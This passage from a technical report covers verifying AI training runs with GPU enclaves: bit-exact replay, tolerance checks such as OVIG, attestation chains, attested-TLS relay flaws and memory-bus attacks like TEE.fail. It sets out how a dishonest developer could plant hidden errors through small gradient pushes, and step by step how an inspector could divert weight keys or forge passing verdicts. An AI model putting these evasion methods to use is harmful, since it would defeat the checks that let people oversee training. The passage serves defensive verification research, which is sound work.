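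## Getting the original run's numbers inside the enclave

An honest replay can end with slightly different weights from the original run, because it may add the same numbers in a different order. The parties can either make the replay repeat the original order, so the results match bit for bit, or agree on how large a difference to accept.

### Why the order of a sum matters

Suppose a computer keeps only four significant digits and has to add 1000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, 1000 + 0.4 rounds to 1000, and adding the second 0.4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1000 + 0.8 rounds to 1001.

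GPUs round constantly, because they keep about seven significant digits in 32-bit arithmetic and only two or three in bf16. Each number in the output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of up to thousands of products. The GPU splits this sum into parts and combines them at the end.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, explains that the order of these additions depends on both hardware and software. The circuits that multiply matrices add products in fixed groups. On an A100, one unit adds eight bf16 products to a running total at a time, and other GPU generations use different groupings. Beyond these groups, the order depends on the kernel, a small program that runs on the GPU. Nvidia's library picks a kernel based on the matrix shapes, the number format and the library version, so changing the batch size can change the kernel and the last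 digits of the result.

The only random part of this is the atomic addition, in which many threads add their results to the same place in memory as each one finishes. The order of the additions depends on small differences in timing, such as which thread had to wait for memory, so it can change every time the program runs.

If one weight differs in its last digit between two training runs, the difference affects the gradients of many other weights in the next step. The two models may still behave almost identically, but the hashes of their checkpoints won't match.

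### What confidential mode changes

Encryption itself doesn't change the numbers. But Nvidia disables or restricts some features in confidential mode, and a training program may then run different kernels, which could change the numbers.

A program that has to do without multicast inside the enclave might add the GPUs' partial results in a different order than the original run did. Nvidia restricts the GPU's event timers because precise timings can leak information. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, the timers can return negative durations. Some libraries time several kernels on the GPU and keep the fastest, so with unreliable timers they may pick a different kernel from the one the original run used.

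Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the same training step with confidential mode on and off, so any claim about whether either change affects the result of a replay is an inference. A developer could test this by running one segment both ways on the same server and comparing the hashes.

Until someone does this, the safest approach is to record which kernels the original run used and force the replay to use them. If confidential mode blocks one of them, the parties would need a substitute that rounds in the same way. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes software that determines from the compiled code whether two kernels always give identical bits. It works on two vendors' chips and can restrict automatic selection to equivalent kernels.

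### Reproducing every bit

Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists what someone must record to make a language model's output reproducible:

- the GPU model
- the exact weights
- how the program split the work between GPUs
- the versions of all the software, including any custom kernels
- the batch size at each step

A training transcript would contain most of this already.

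To test the list, Cankaya ran unmodified inference software on rented GPUs, without any of the settings that force repeatable results. When everything on the list stayed the same, almost all the models produced identical output every time, even on different A100s from two cloud companies. The exceptions were a few models whose weights had been rounded to small integers. Cankaya traced the variation to a kernel that used atomic additions, and one of the affected models became repeatable with a different kernel.

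Splitting a model by layers across one, two or four GPUs gave the same results, which is encouraging for a replay that loads a few layers at a time onto a single server. But upgrading Nvidia's CUDA software from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed a model's internal values by 1% to 5%. An enclave would therefore need the libraries from the original run, even if they were out of date.

Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the GPU's rounding on an ordinary CPU. For one type of block in Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, its output matched the GPU's bit for bit on four types of GPU, including the H100. For the more complicated attention block, it matched all 71 million values that Cankaya compared. An inspector could therefore check some results without owning the GPU that produced them. The rounding errors can also reveal whether a developer lied about its GPUs or batch size, because the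 claimed setup would usually produce different last digits.

However, these results cover only inference. Training adds the backward pass and the all-reduce, and Cankaya warns that both can introduce atomic additions. For example, FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention library, uses them in parts of its backward pass for Hopper GPUs, although it also has a deterministic setting.

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, tackled training directly. Most of them work at Gensyn, and they wanted a client to be able to hire several untrusted companies to train a model and compare the results. For this they wrote RepOps, a library that replaces standard GPU operations with versions that always add in the same order. In a matrix multiplication, RepOps lets the GPU calculate different output numbers at the same time, but the products within each one have to be added in a fixed sequence.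 Different GPUs then give identical results, at a cost in speed:

| Task | GPU | Extra time with RepOps |
|---|---|---|
| Training DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
| Training Llama-3.1-1B | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| Training Llama-3.1-1B | T4, 16 GB | 374% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

The original run would have to use RepOps too, because the replay can only match additions done in the same order. A 67% slowdown would be acceptable for a replay of 3% of a run, but the developer would face it on all its training. That is far more than the 20% slowdown that Shavit thought developers would resist. Cankaya's approach leaves the original run unchanged and makes the replay match it.

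Faster deterministic kernels may be possible. Cankaya reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, claims minimal overhead for the ones it built for its V4 model. *Taming Bitwise Behavior* also reports acceptable overhead from making a compiler keep a fixed order.

RepOps has so far worked only on single GPUs with 32-bit numbers, whereas large runs use many GPUs and mostly 16-bit arithmetic. Arun and colleagues expect the same principle to extend to all-reduces but leave that to future work.

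The main objection to bit-exact replay is that a single nondeterministic component makes it fail. If one kernel in the backward pass uses atomic additions, an honest developer's segments will fail the check, and better records won't help because nothing logs the order in which the threads finished. Developers would therefore have to remove such kernels before training starts, so the method would be of little use for checking existing models trained without this in mind.

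### When an honest replay fails

Even a fully deterministic run could fail a replay because of a hardware fault. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on verification between rival states, notes that a mismatch doesn't reveal its cause, which could be cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or a bug in the checking software. The threat of detection deters less if a cheat can blame a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if the inspector treats every mismatch as a violation. The draft recommends that the parties agree in advance on a series of investigations, each disclosing more than the last, that ends in a finding of error or malice.

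Verde includes a procedure that could help with this. When two companies return different models, a referee with little computing power finds out where they diverged:

1. Each company sends hashes of its checkpoints, and the referee finds the first one that differs.
2. The companies repeat the training just before that checkpoint, hashing more often, until they have narrowed the disagreement to a single step.
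3. They hash the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step, and the referee finds the first operation on which they disagree.
4. If the inputs match but the outputs don't, the referee recomputes that operation.

With 20 checkpoints at each level, the companies repeat less than 6% of the training. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing power required to run the model.

After a failed replay, the developer could repeat the segment on its own machines and search for the first point where the results differ from the enclave's. This might show, for example, that confidential mode had changed a kernel. But if the developer couldn't reproduce its own checkpoint either, the search wouldn't be enough to tell a temporary hardware fault from a false record. The inspector's best option would then be to replay more segments, because an honest developer should pass nearly all of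 them.

### Accepting a tolerance

The alternative is to let the enclave use whatever kernels it has and accept results that are close enough. *OVIG* sets the tolerance by measuring how much honest replays differ. Its method is designed for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model.

In *OVIG*, a checker replays an interval of training and then computes two gradients on the same batch, one at the weights it reached and one at the weights the company committed to. It sorts the differences between the gradients by size and compares them with limits at many points in the distribution, because a single total could hide a large change to a few weights. The method uses gradients because some parts of the training procedure can shrink a deviation before it shows up in the weights.

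The limits come from honest replays on ten GPU models, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. In the first tests, the limits wrongly rejected at most 0.433% of honest steps. That sounds small, but an inspector replaying 300 segments at that rate would fail an honest developer at least once with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.00433)³⁰⁰ ≈ 73%

Tripling the limits, as *OVIG* does in its attack tests, mostly prevents false rejections. The false rejection rate fell to 0.1% or less when the limits were reused with a different input length or different trained layers, but was 1.1% with a different dataset. Even at 0.1%, there is a 26% chance of at least one false failure in 300 replays, so the parties would need a rule for repeating failed segments.

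Looser limits give a dishonest developer more room to cheat. They could add a small push to each gradient, always in the same direction and below the limit. Each replay starts from a checkpoint that the developer committed to, which already includes the pushes from earlier segments, so it measures only the push within its own segment. Over 10,000 segments, the pushes could add up to a change the inspector would never have accepted all at once.

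*OVIG* tests an attack of this kind in which the trainer nudges the model towards chosen wrong answers as hard as the check allows. Without any check, the attack succeeded for 86% of the chosen examples on Qwen3-4B. With *OVIG*'s limits it succeeded for none, because the largest push that passed was around a millionth of full strength. An older method, which measures only the distance between the final weights, did much worse on long segments:

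| Steps between checks | Attack success, distance between weights | Attack success, *OVIG* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 13% | 0% |
| 400 | 31% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 0% |

Testing the finished model is a poor substitute for these checks. In another *OVIG* experiment, an image model learned all ten of the attacker's chosen errors, but its accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

The results are promising, but the attack tests trained only part of each model (for example, about 25 million of Qwen3-4B's 4 billion parameters). *OVIG* also excludes attacks that tamper directly with the optimizer state, which a treaty replay would have to check. With five checkers and a 5% sample, *OVIG* added 14.3% to the computation.

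*OVIG* doesn't keep the training data secret from the checkers, but an enclave could. The enclave should probably also take the measurements that set the limits, because a developer that took them itself could make its "honest" runs deliberately noisy to get looser limits.

### Enclaves that check an ordinary GPU

A replay could also leave the GPU unprotected and have a CPU enclave check its computations, as AFTUNE does. The GPU then needs no confidential mode, but it processes the training data and weights in plaintext.

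*GOAT* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2020) proposed an early version three years before Nvidia released its confidential mode. An Intel enclave chooses each batch, and the GPU calculates the gradient. The enclave then updates the weights and recomputes randomly chosen steps. It also clips gradients, shrinking any that exceed a set size, so that a single false gradient can't move the model far. An attacker who wants to plant a hidden behaviour therefore has to cheat in many steps, which makes it more likely that the enclave will recompute one of them and catch the attack.

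The enclave can check a matrix multiplication with a random test, which takes far fewer operations on large matrices than repeating the multiplication. On one family of image models, this made checking up to twice as fast. Overall, Asvadishirehjini and colleagues' system trained models 2 to 20 times faster than training entirely inside the enclave, with a target of a 99.9% chance of catching the attacks they tested. They intended the system for data that doesn't need to be secret, such as public photographs of traffic signs.

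*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (September 2026) updates this design for differentially private training, which limits each example's influence and adds random noise so that the finished model reveals little about any one person's data. The noise makes the model worse, so a company might be tempted to leave it out and claim that it had added the noise.

The GPU sends the enclave its gradient for each step, and only then does the enclave decide at random whether to check it. The GPU can't cheat selectively, because the decision doesn't exist until it has committed to an answer. The checks run in the background while training continues. At a checking rate of 10%, this added 4.4% to 14.9% to the training time of small language models, compared with 8.0 to 9.2 times the normal time for training entirely inside the enclave. If 50 steps are false, the chance of catching at least one is

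1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

In the attacks tested, the company gained little from fewer than 50 false steps, or less than 1% of the language-model runs. Even that number might be too high under a treaty that banned certain data.

The design also addresses small pushes that add up. The CPU and the GPU round differently, so the enclave has to allow some difference, but it adds up the differences and stops the run if the total gets too high. If a difference is unusually large, the enclave repeats the calculation with 64-bit numbers to see whether rounding could explain it. For the GPT-2 models, the chance that a run passes with more than 9.5 units of hidden deviation is at most 5%. One unit is the largest gradient that clipping allows, and in tests it had about the same effect as one completely false step. A replay could keep a similar total for the segments it checks, but it would have to estimate the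 total for the rest.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* claims that requiring bit-exact agreement between the CPU and the GPU would stop every honest run. Cankaya's program makes a CPU match a GPU by imitating each rounding step, so these failures may not be inevitable. But the program covers only inference, and Cankaya estimates that the imitation takes at least ten times as much computation.

In both designs, only the developer could safely host the check, because any other host could read the weights and data on the GPU. CPU speed is another limit. The language models in the 2026 tests had fewer than half a billion parameters, and the checks already began to slow training of the larger ones.

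### Runs trained on other companies' chips

A CPU enclave can check work from any type of chip, which matters because Nvidia appears to be the only major supplier whose AI chips have their own confidential mode. The blogger elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a survey that seems to date from early 2026, compared Nvidia's GPUs with the main alternatives:

| Chip | Own confidential mode | Related protection |
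|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell | Yes | – |
| AMD Instinct | No | Encrypted connection to a confidential VM |
| Google TPU | No | Secure start-up; confidential VMs on the CPU |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | No | Isolation from other customers; attestation of software before it receives the weights |

At a workshop in October 2025, a Google representative confirmed that TPUs didn't support confidential computing and said that more demand might get it onto Google's roadmap. Google or the others may have added a confidential mode since. The survey's verdict on Google and Amazon rests partly on their chips' lack of memory encryption. The H100 doesn't encrypt its memory either, so the more important difference is that an H100 can block the host from reading its memory and attest that it is doing so.

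Anthropic trains models on TPUs and Trainium as well as Nvidia GPUs, according to elsiejang1. A replay of a TPU run inside an Nvidia enclave would use different arithmetic circuits and kernels, so it almost certainly wouldn't match bit for bit. The developer would also have to convert its training code, and both sides would have to agree that the conversion hadn't changed the calculation.

A tolerance could cover some of the difference. *OVIG*'s limits already accommodate one AMD chip, the MI300X, but its tests don't include TPUs or Trainium. Cankaya expects that imitating the rounding would also work for AMD's chips, because other researchers have measured how those chips add numbers. Someone would first have to make those measurements for TPUs.

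## What an attestation report proves, and the relay flaw of 2026

The inspector relies on attestation reports to know which program and hardware produced a replay's numbers, even when those numbers are right. The developer relies on the reports earlier, before it sends its decryption keys. If someone forges a report, or passes off one machine's report as another's, the enclave may protect neither the inspector nor the developer.

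### From the chip's key to the developer's key

For a replay on one H100, the chain of evidence runs roughly like this:

1. At the factory, Nvidia stores a private key in each GPU by permanently setting tiny fuses in the chip. The GPU can sign with this key but is designed never to reveal it.
2. Nvidia issues a certificate for the matching public key, confirming that it belongs to a genuine H100. This certificate leads through several others to a root certificate, whose private key Nvidia holds.
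3. When the GPU starts, it hashes its firmware and records its settings, such as whether confidential mode is on. These records are called measurements.
4. Once the driver has set up its encrypted session with the GPU, the GPU returns a signed report containing its measurements and a fresh random number from the VM.
5. The CPU signs a separate report on the VM, which covers the software the VM booted and the version of the CPU's firmware. On Intel processors, a small dedicated enclave does the signing. AMD's firmware derives its signing key from secrets in the chip and from the firmware version, so a chip with outdated firmware can't sign as if it were up to date.
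6. Checking software compares both reports with reference values. Nvidia publishes signed lists of the correct measurements for each version of its driver and firmware. The developer and the inspector work out the value for the replay image themselves.
7. If everything matches, the developer sends its decryption keys.

The GPU's report contains nothing about the VM, and the CPU doesn't measure the GPU, so software has to connect the two. The CPU's report shows that the VM booted an image that checks the GPU, from which the reader infers that the check took place. An attacker who can forge the CPU's report can therefore lie about the GPU too, which is how TEE.fail could use another machine's GPU report. In April, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that could forge AMD's reports using software alone, according to Tom's Hardware. AMD has issued firmware updates, so the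 parties would have to reject any report from older firmware.

### Who runs each check

Nvidia offers an online attestation service that checks the GPU report a VM sends it and returns a signed result. Nvidia also publishes a verifier that runs inside the VM, but by default it still contacts Nvidia to get reference values and check for revoked certificates.

| Check | Who can run it | Possible without a connection to the manufacturer? |
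|---|---|---|
| GPU's signature and certificates | Nvidia's service, or a verifier in the replay image | Yes |
| GPU's firmware and driver | The same | Yes, with reference files downloaded earlier |
| Revoked GPU certificates | Nvidia | Only with a stored answer, which goes out of date |
| CPU's signature and firmware version | Developer and inspector, separately | Yes, with certificates downloaded earlier |
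| Replay image | Developer and inspector, separately | Yes |

A replay could therefore run in a building with no internet connection, with staff bringing in new reference files and revocation lists at agreed intervals. Between deliveries, the verifier might accept a GPU whose key Nvidia already knew was stolen. The online service avoids that delay, but it lets Nvidia see when replays take place and makes the verifier rely on Nvidia's servers to check every GPU.

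The developer and the inspector should each check the CPU's report with their own software, because neither has a reason to trust the other's result. The developer needs to finish its check before it releases its keys, while the inspector can wait until the replay is over.

### What a valid report leaves open

The GPU's report covers its firmware and settings, and the CPU's covers the image the VM booted but not the files the VM reads from disk afterwards. Both reports would therefore look the same if a developer loaded a checkpoint from a different run.

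A report also doesn't show that the replay program is correct, because the hardware measures and signs a faulty program just as accurately. In August, Edgeless Systems, a German company, disclosed a critical flaw in Contrast, its software for running programs in confidential VMs. The policies that Contrast generated, which are meant to specify exactly what may run, failed to detect some substitutions of a program's image. The attestation signatures could still be valid after such a substitution.

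A report also describes the machine at only one moment. In September, Privasys, another supplier of enclave software, disclosed a flaw that let an attacker exploit the gap between checking a machine and using it. Replaying a segment may take hours, so the parties would want one report at the start and a new one at the end.

### A readable image and hashed inputs

Both sides can guard against a faulty program by reading and building the replay image themselves, but it is hard to get matching builds. The same source code often compiles into slightly different files because, for example, a compiler may record the time or process the files in a different order. The parties have to standardize their tools and settings until both builds produce the same hash. Nvidia's CUDA software is closed, so for that part they can only confirm that they have the same file.

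For the inputs, they can use a 64-byte field in the CPU's report that the VM's software fills in. At the end of a segment, the checking program could join the relevant hashes together and hash the result:

R = SHA-512(N ‖ H(start) ‖ H(batches) ‖ H(code) ‖ H(end) ‖ H(GPU report) ‖ verdict)

Here N is a fresh random number from the inspector, H is a hash, "start" and "end" are the two checkpoints, "code" includes the settings, and ‖ joins items end to end. SHA-512 produces 64 bytes, so R exactly fills the field. The inspector already has the hashes that the developer committed to during training. It receives the verdict and the GPU's report, calculates its own R and compares it with the signed value. If the enclave loaded any other checkpoint, the two values won't match.

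This works only together with the readable image. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) points out that AMD's firmware signs whatever the VM puts in the field without interpreting it. A dishonest program could fill the field with the committed hashes and never open the files.

### Checking one machine and talking to another

The same field also links a report to the encrypted connection over which the developer will send its keys. In 2026, researchers showed that many products did this badly.

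These connections use TLS, the protocol that encrypts traffic to websites. Normally, the server proves its name with a certificate from a recognised authority. In attested TLS, the client also checks an attestation report, often during the handshake, when the connection is being set up. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) reports that some designs send the report in place of the usual certificate. In those designs, the client learns what kind of machine and software it has reached, but not whose machine it is.

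This permits two attacks. In a diversion, the attacker sends the client to a different genuine enclave that runs the same approved software. Slides from a 2026 talk at FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, explain that the report doesn't cover the server's name, so the client could end up in another data centre. This is dangerous if the attacker physically controls that data centre and can open up the machine.

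In a relay, the report comes from the right enclave, but the encrypted connection ends at the attacker's computer. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) already warned that a compromised machine could claim another machine's properties.

### Seven ways to bind the report

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, studied what designs put in the report's free field to prevent a relay. They used ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks while assuming that the ciphers themselves are sound. The condition they tested was

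Client(e, x) and Server(e, y) ⇒ x = y

If the client accepts a report e on a connection with secret x, and the enclave issued e on a connection with secret y, then x must equal y. If the secrets differ, there are two connections, with someone in between.

They tested four values and three combinations of them:

- the random number that a TLS client always sends
- a separate random number that the client sends for attestation
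- the "early exporter", a value that both sides calculate from the client's first message
- the server's public key
- the attestation number with the early exporter
- the attestation number with the public key
- the attestation number with both

None of the seven prevented relays. A random number fails because the attacker can pass it to the genuine enclave and return the resulting report to the client. The early exporter is fixed before the server replies, so it can't show who replied. The public key works better because the server has to sign the handshake with the matching private key, but an attacker who has stolen that key can sign in the enclave's place.

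The condition has three levels of strictness, depending on which of the connection's secrets x and y stand for. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026), a message to the group that maintains TLS, reports that all seven fail even the weakest level. The strictest level concerns the key that encrypts the client's actual data, such as a decryption key for a model. Sardar and colleagues conclude that attestation during the handshake can reach at most the middle level, because the client hasn't yet finished authenticating the server.

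The severity of the flaw depends on how easily an attacker could steal the private key. The US government's vulnerability database entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, lists physical access to the server, side channels and attacks on the processor's speculative execution as possible ways to steal it. Sardar and colleagues add that the key might be predictable if the machine's random numbers are poor. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random values while signalling success, although nobody has shown that this broke an attested TLS product.

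An attacker who can take keys out of an enclave may not be able to take the weights too. The private key is a few dozen bytes and a checkpoint can be terabytes, so a slow leak that would take years to extract the weights could reveal the key in moments. Attacks on designs that used only a random number didn't require stealing anything.

Steve Van Lare, an executive at the enclave software company Anjuna, writes in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (2026) that the research found a flaw in one way of tying a report to a network connection and didn't break the hardware's root of trust. Anjuna sells an alternative, but the distinction is fair because the flaw affects the link between an outside client and the VM. The GPU's own report and its session with the driver work separately.

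### Products and fixes

CVE-2026-33697, published in March with a severity of 7.5 out of 10, formally covers only Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI. Versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 have the flaw on both Intel and AMD processors. NVD said that no patch existed at the time, but Snyk's *Origin Validation Error Affecting github.com/ultravioletrs/cocos/agent package* now gives version 0.9.0 as the fix. Researchers found the same type of weakness elsewhere:

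| Product | What the report was tied to | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Attestation number and public key | Redesigned in version 0.9.0 |
| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | Attestation number and public key | Flaw acknowledged in July; still vulnerable, according to Sardar and colleagues |
| Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp | TLS random number, later attestation number and public key | Still vulnerable, according to Sardar and colleagues |
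| Confidential Computing Consortium prototype | Attestation number and public key | Withdrawn in July |
| Privasys libraries | Nothing specific to the connection | Two libraries moved to attestation after the handshake |

The security company Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's design without finding the relay flaw. Sardar attributes this to the lack of formal methods, the kind of mathematical analysis that ProVerif performs.

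In Cocos AI's new design, the client and server first complete an ordinary handshake. The client then sends a random number, and the enclave puts this value in the report:

binding = Hash(public key ‖ TLS-Exporter(label, random number))

The TLS-Exporter function derives its output from the connection's secrets. An attacker in the middle has separate connections to the client and the enclave, with different secrets, so the value in the genuine report won't match the one the client calculates. Oina and Miladinovic write in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, the developers' account of the change, that a stolen private key no longer makes a relay possible.

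The client still has to make the comparison correctly. In August, Cocos AI published two more critical flaws in its handshake attestation. In one, the check for AMD processors could accept a report with the field missing or empty. In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108268* (2026) listed a critical flaw in Privasys's enclave software, including the version for GPUs. That flaw is in the same broad category, failure to validate where something came from, but may be a separate bug.

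Other remedies don't change existing TLS software. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attests that the server's one-time contribution to the shared secret came from inside the protected VM, and holds back outgoing data until that check succeeds. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes proving which organisation owns the attested machine, so that a client can refuse machines whose owners might attack them. That would help if the replay runs at a trusted third party's site, but it would do little for a developer if the inspector owns the machine.

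### Weight keys sent to the wrong machine

Suppose an inspector hosts a replay of a trillion-parameter model. The developer's encrypted checkpoint, about 12 TB, is already on the inspector's disks, and the developer is about to send the 32-byte key that unlocks it. If the software uses one of the weak bindings, the inspector could proceed as follows:

1. The developer's key server opens a connection to the replay machine and sends a random number. The connection actually ends at another of the inspector's computers.
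2. That computer passes the random number to the genuine enclave and returns the genuine report. If the report also includes the enclave's public key, the inspector must already have stolen the private key.
3. The key server finds every signature and measurement in order and sends the weight key.
4. The inspector decrypts the checkpoint on an ordinary computer. It also forwards the key to the enclave, which runs the segment and reports a pass.

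The developer would see a normal replay. Using a different key for each segment would offer limited protection, because every checkpoint contains a complete set of weights, so one late segment would give the inspector something close to the finished model.

The parties could block a diversion by recording the processors' identity numbers when they install the replay machine. Sardar and colleagues list several objections to handshake attestation, including the question of how a client learns which numbers are legitimate. That question should be easier to answer under an inspection agreement, where staff from both sides can be in the room, than for a customer of a distant cloud company. But a list of processors doesn't stop a relay, because the report does come from the listed machine. To stop a relay, the developer should release its keys only after a completed handshake, and only to an enclave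 whose report includes a value derived from that connection's secrets.

If the developer hosts the replay, the risk from a stolen private key is instead a forged verdict. In the scheme described earlier, the checking program signs the verdict with a private key whose public key appears in the attestation report, so a developer who extracted the private key could sign a false "passed". If the verdict is inside R, which the CPU signs, the developer would have to steal the CPU's attestation key or alter the program while it runs.

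### The manufacturers' signatures

All these remedies assume that the manufacturers sign honestly. A replay on Hopper or Blackwell relies on two American companies, Nvidia for the GPU and either Intel or AMD for the CPU. On a Vera Rubin rack, Nvidia makes both.

Whoever controls a manufacturer's root key can issue a valid certificate for a chip that doesn't exist. A program on an ordinary computer could then sign reports as that chip. If the United States were inspecting a rival state's developer, it could use such a program to collect the weight keys. If the rival were inspecting an American developer, the program could sign passing reports for segments that nobody had replayed. There is no public evidence that any manufacturer has issued such a certificate, but a rival state would have to consider whether the US government could secretly order one to.

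The manufacturers could also stop the inspections without forging anything. Nvidia could revoke a GPU's certificate or stop publishing reference values for new drivers. An agreement could require the parties to stockpile files and machines, though they would eventually be running old software with known flaws.

A spokesperson for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) told The Register that confidential computing alone "cannot satisfy the requirements for digital sovereignty". The agency was commenting on European cloud services, where the customer's government and the American manufacturer's are allies.

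China has its own confidential VMs, and Gu and Chen's group tested its system on one from the Chinese processor maker Hygon. Using Hygon's processors for a replay would reverse the problem, because the American side would have to trust a Chinese root key. The GPU's report would still depend on Nvidia.

A suspicious government could buy Nvidia's chips through ordinary dealers and take some apart to look for hidden functions. That might give it some confidence in the design, but it would not show who has copies of the root key.

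## TEE.fail and other attacks through memory

A host can forge attestation reports with a signing key from one processor, without the manufacturer's root key. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, October 2025) showed that someone with access to an Intel server could steal such a key. The researchers took the key from a machine that Intel's checks still rated as fully up to date, so a client checking its reports would have seen nothing wrong.

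The attack requires physical access to the server's memory modules and control of its operating system. A host has both, but few hackers do. The researchers placed an interposer between the processor and a memory module and recorded the encrypted traffic.

The equipment cost less than $1,000, much of it second-hand, and Chuang and colleagues say hobbyists could do the same. Earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000, a figure that goes back to *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues, whose attack revealed only which memory addresses a program used. Governments could always have afforded the higher price, but the lower one puts the attack within reach of a single corrupt technician.

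Chuang and colleagues tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. Intel's security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), also covers fourth-generation Xeon and the newer Xeon 6. A replay on Hopper or Blackwell GPUs would probably use recent server processors like these.

### Encryption that repeats itself

The CPU encrypts a confidential VM's memory, but with a weaker method than the one that protects traffic between the CPU and the GPU. In simplified form,

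C = E(K, address, P)

Here P is a 16-byte block of data, K is the key, and C is the ciphertext that reaches the memory module. Writing the same data to the same address twice gives the same ciphertext, because nothing else in the formula changes between writes. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption.

If a program keeps a yes-or-no answer at a fixed address, an observer on the memory bus sees one ciphertext for yes and another for no. The observer can tell when the answer changes and, after learning which ciphertext means yes, can read every later answer without the key. Chuang and colleagues used similar repetitions in ciphertext to work out Intel's signing key.

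The AES-GCM encryption on the PCIe bus avoids this with its message numbers, and its tags expose any changes. Doing both for all of a server's memory would add a lot of overhead, because the processor would have to store and fetch extra data for every block. A 16-byte tag for every 64 bytes would take 250 GB of storage for 1 TB of memory. Intel's earlier enclaves, on ordinary PCs, had stronger encryption but could protect much less memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up some of that strength to raise the limit from 512 MB to 1 TB.

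Without a tag and a record of the latest write, a processor also can't tell whether a block it reads is the one it last wrote. It may accept an old block that was once valid or, in some designs, a block from another address. The replay's verdict depends on the checking program reading its own data correctly, so this weakness threatens the verdict as well as the enclave's secrets.

Ciphertext hiding, a feature AMD added to its Zen 5 processors, stops the hypervisor from reading a VM's encrypted memory, but it doesn't stop a device on the memory bus from doing so. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential VM on a Zen 5 machine, but they don't report stealing the processor's attestation key. The result still matters for an AMD server because some relay attacks need a stolen key of this kind.

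### A GPU report from another computer

Chuang and colleagues could forge the CPU's report, which clients rely on to connect the GPU to the VM. They therefore didn't need to read the GPU's own memory, which an interposer on the server's memory can't reach.

They tested this on dstack, a toolkit from the company Phala Network for running programs in Intel confidential VMs. The deception works roughly like this:

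1. The host signs a CPU report with the stolen key. According to the report, an approved program is running in a confidential VM, but the program is really on an unprotected computer.
2. The client also asks for evidence of a protected GPU. The host supplies a report from a genuine Nvidia GPU in a different computer.
3. The client finds that both reports are valid and sends its data, which the host can read.

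Chuang and colleagues used this method on a program for hosting code notebooks and on a chat interface for a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while running with no protection. The researchers didn't break the GPU's encryption or steal any Nvidia key.

A fresh random number in the GPU's report doesn't prevent this, because the other GPU can sign a new report on request. Tying the report to one VM wouldn't be enough either. A host with a stolen CPU key could fake the VM too, connect it to a genuine GPU and read whatever the GPU sent back.

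The team also attacked two blockchain services. In BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions, they showed that a dishonest operator could read secret settings and trade ahead of customers. In Secret Network, all the machines shared one master key, so one compromised machine exposed the whole network's secrets. A developer that gave every replay machine the same decryption key would take the same risk.

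Operators of such services often let anyone with a valid attestation report join, wherever their machine is. The problem is worse for a replay, because everyone knows in advance that the host might be hostile. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* page notes that people already use enclaves to train proprietary AI models.

### WireTap and Battering RAM

Two teams had published similar attacks a month or so earlier. WireTap came from Georgia Tech and Purdue, and TEE.fail extends it. Battering RAM came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham.

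| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of server memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Protection attacked | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| What the device does | Reads traffic | Redirects memory accesses | Reads traffic |
| Cost of equipment | Up to about $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |

SGX is Intel's older type of enclave, which protects part of a program instead of a whole VM. The electronic test equipment maker Keysight (2025) puts the cost of the two DDR4 attacks at $50 to $1,000. The WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that their attack mainly breaks secrecy and Battering RAM mainly breaks integrity, but that both make SGX and SEV easy to defeat.

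TEE.fail is the most relevant of these attacks to a modern replay. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* explains that the attack works on the newest confidential VMs, which Nvidia's GPU protection relies on for its trust. Battering RAM could still affect a replay on an older AMD server.

An attacker might also need little time to use Battering RAM. According to KU Leuven, limited access to the motherboard is enough, for example by maintenance staff, and the attack leaves no trace. The same team had broken AMD's protection in 2024 with BadRAM, which used equipment costing $10 (SecurityWeek, 2025). Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, but Battering RAM gets around them.

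This weakens Shavit's argument that a later inspection would catch most physical tampering. An interposer sits outside the chip, and an attacker who removes it before the inspection may leave no evidence.

### Whose job it was to stop this

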